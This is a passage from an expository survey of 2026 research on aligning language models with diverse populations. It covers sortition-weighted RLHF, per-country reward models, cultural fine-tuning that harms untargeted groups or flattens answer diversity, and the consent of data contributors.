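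To keep disagreement on record, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose in *Living constitutions* that a national model's constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. They use Denmark as their example. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, and the same committee would draft both so that the minority's version isn't worse written. The record would also show if one group kept losing.

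In a simulation, the process stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. Simulated citizens are much simpler than real ones, though. Someone also has to design the process before the public has authorised anyone to do so.

### Making existing raters more representative

A developer may also be able to correct an unrepresentative group of raters without recruiting anyone. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed the lottery that organisers use to choose citizens' assemblies. From PRISM's participants, it drew a panel of 145 people who matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. One model learned only from this panel. Another learned from everyone, with each person's ratings weighted by their chance of being drawn:

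training error = (1/k) × Σ πᵢ × Lᵢ

Here k is the size of the panel, πᵢ is person i's chance of selection, and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that person's comparisons. Suppose there are 400 raters under age 30 and 40 raters over age 65, and the panel needs 30 from each group. A younger rater has a 7.5% chance of selection and an older one has a 75% chance, so each older rater counts ten times as much as a younger one.

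Sana and colleagues compared the models' answers with a 75-clause version of the American public's constitution. The panel's model came first under six ranking methods, and the weighted model beat one trained on everybody equally. This is encouraging, but it rests on a single panel, and training on PRISM's ordinary American sample also beat training on everyone. The panel also included people from outside the United States, so a Chilean could fill the place of an American of the same age, education and religion, though the two might disagree about guns or health care.

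### A reward model for each country

Oh and colleagues also started from PRISM, but they wanted a separate reward model for each country. They used ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), weights individual comparisons differently rather than whole groups of people.

It begins with a general reward model that stands in for mainstream taste. If a Mexican rater and the general model prefer the same answer, that comparison says little about Mexico in particular, so SCPO can discard it. It weights each remaining comparison as follows:

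weight = min(1, exp((r₊ − r₋)/β))

The general model scores the rater's preferred answer r₊ and the rejected answer r₋, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a comparison where the rejected answer scores 0.5 higher gets a weight of 0.61. If it scores 3 higher, the weight is only 0.05, so mild disagreements with the mainstream count much more than strong ones.

The researchers chose this rule because a strong disagreement may be a mistake or an extreme view. But it could also be the clearest sign of a real cultural difference, and the method cannot separate these cases.

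Oh and colleagues report the largest gain for Mexico, where accuracy at predicting raters' preferences rose from 60.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 67.7%. Average accuracy across the seven countries rose by only 0.6 points, or 1.3 after the researchers adjusted the settings. With Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, the best version gained 0.15 points on average, and the full method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

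Even the Mexican result is uncertain. A country needed just over 20 participants to be included, and the researchers set aside about 15% of them for testing, so a score could depend on a handful of people. All the conversations were also in English, so the Mexican and Chilean participants were unusual in their own countries.

### Correcting one population can harm another

Survey data is cheaper than new ratings. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used the World Values Survey to find the groups that a model represents worst, then fine-tuned the model on those groups' answers. They described 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked models to answer as a member of each. The test question asked how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Error was the distance W/(N − 1) that Santurkar and colleagues subtract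 from 1 in their agreement score, so 0 is a perfect match.

The Polish model Bielik did worst on five groups of Americans. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, for example, 37% chose 10, but the model answered 5 about 90% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,180 of these groups' answers to other questions, none of them about religion. The average error for the five groups fell by 16.8%, which suggests the model had learned something general about them.

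But the model's answers had become more religious for everyone. Its error rose by 50.2% for Chinese groups, who mostly consider God unimportant, and fell by 10.4% for Slovaks, whose answers resemble Americans'. The five worst-represented groups were all American before the correction and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average error across all the untargeted groups did not change significantly, because the gains and losses partly cancelled out.

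The same treatment failed for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model that represented Chinese people worse than it did Americans or Slovaks. Fine-tuning it on Chinese answers raised its error for the targeted groups by 13.9%. The study covers one question and three countries, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to check every group separately after a correction.

### How a closer match can reduce variety

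Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a different drawback of cultural fine-tuning. They trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then asked them to answer as particular respondents, such as a married woman of a given age and class in Nigeria. For questions with an ordered scale, they measured the similarity of two answers with Santurkar and colleagues' agreement formula, where W is now the number of steps between the answers. For other questions, they scored matching answers as 1 and different answers as 0.

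Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real respondents. Diversity is the average difference between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but the diversity of their answers fell from 17.5–31.2 to below 11. The real respondents' diversity was 37.9. They used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models used 1.1 to 1.7.

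A calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose 60% of a group chooses A and 40% chooses B, and the descriptions don't reveal who chose which. A model that always answers A matches 60% of the respondents, while one that randomly answers A 60% of the time and B otherwise matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on average. The second model represents the group better but gets a lower alignment score.

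However, the models didn't always choose the majority's answer. When asked in the survey how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "Do not trust very much". The researchers suggest that this was a safe choice because it lies between other common answers. But their figures imply that always choosing the majority's answer would have scored about 79, compared with 74 for the models' choice, so this explanation is incomplete.

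They also propose a deeper cause. Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions that use few independent directions in their internal numbers, so fine-tuning may leave too little room to represent many cultures. To look for this, they recorded which internal units were most active on the survey questions. In most cases, under 10% of the units active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards, and the new set was smaller. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't test whether giving the model more room would restore variety. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation may have different effects.

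Treating a country as a single community risks flattening the differences within it. In the survey behind Community Alignment, people within each of the five countries differed widely, and Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide internal minorities. A "Nigerian" setting that gives every Nigerian the same answer would be a stereotype even if that answer came from a good survey. In the fine-tuning study, alignment with one Nigerian profile fell in every model family, in the worst case from 51.5 to 37.6 for a Qwen model. Asking users what they want avoids some of this, but they have to reveal more about themselves.

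### Consent and control

Raters and survey respondents usually know they are taking part in research. PRISM's participants gave informed consent and earned £9 an hour, and Community Alignment's earned between $28 and $90. Most people whose posts and articles end up in a pretraining corpus had no such choice. Kirk and colleagues call their participation involuntary, and Huang and colleagues distinguish including people's text from letting them take part in decisions about the model.

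Paid contributors have limited control too. Kirk and colleagues point out that they rarely share in a model's profits. Once a dataset is public, they also have little say in what others build with it. PRISM's terms forbid attempts to identify participants, but its contributors could hardly have known that their ratings would later be used to represent those of American adults.

An individual's consent is also different from a community's. A speaker of a small language can license her family stories, but her neighbours may consider the ceremonies they describe private. A community council could negotiate on everyone's behalf, although members may dispute its authority.

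A community that withholds its text also takes a risk, because a model may then learn about it only from outsiders. Developers could reduce this risk by paying for text that a community chooses to write, and by agreeing in advance what they may use it for and whether the community can later withdraw it. Text is easy to withdraw before training, but afterwards the developer may have to retrain the model to remove what it learned.
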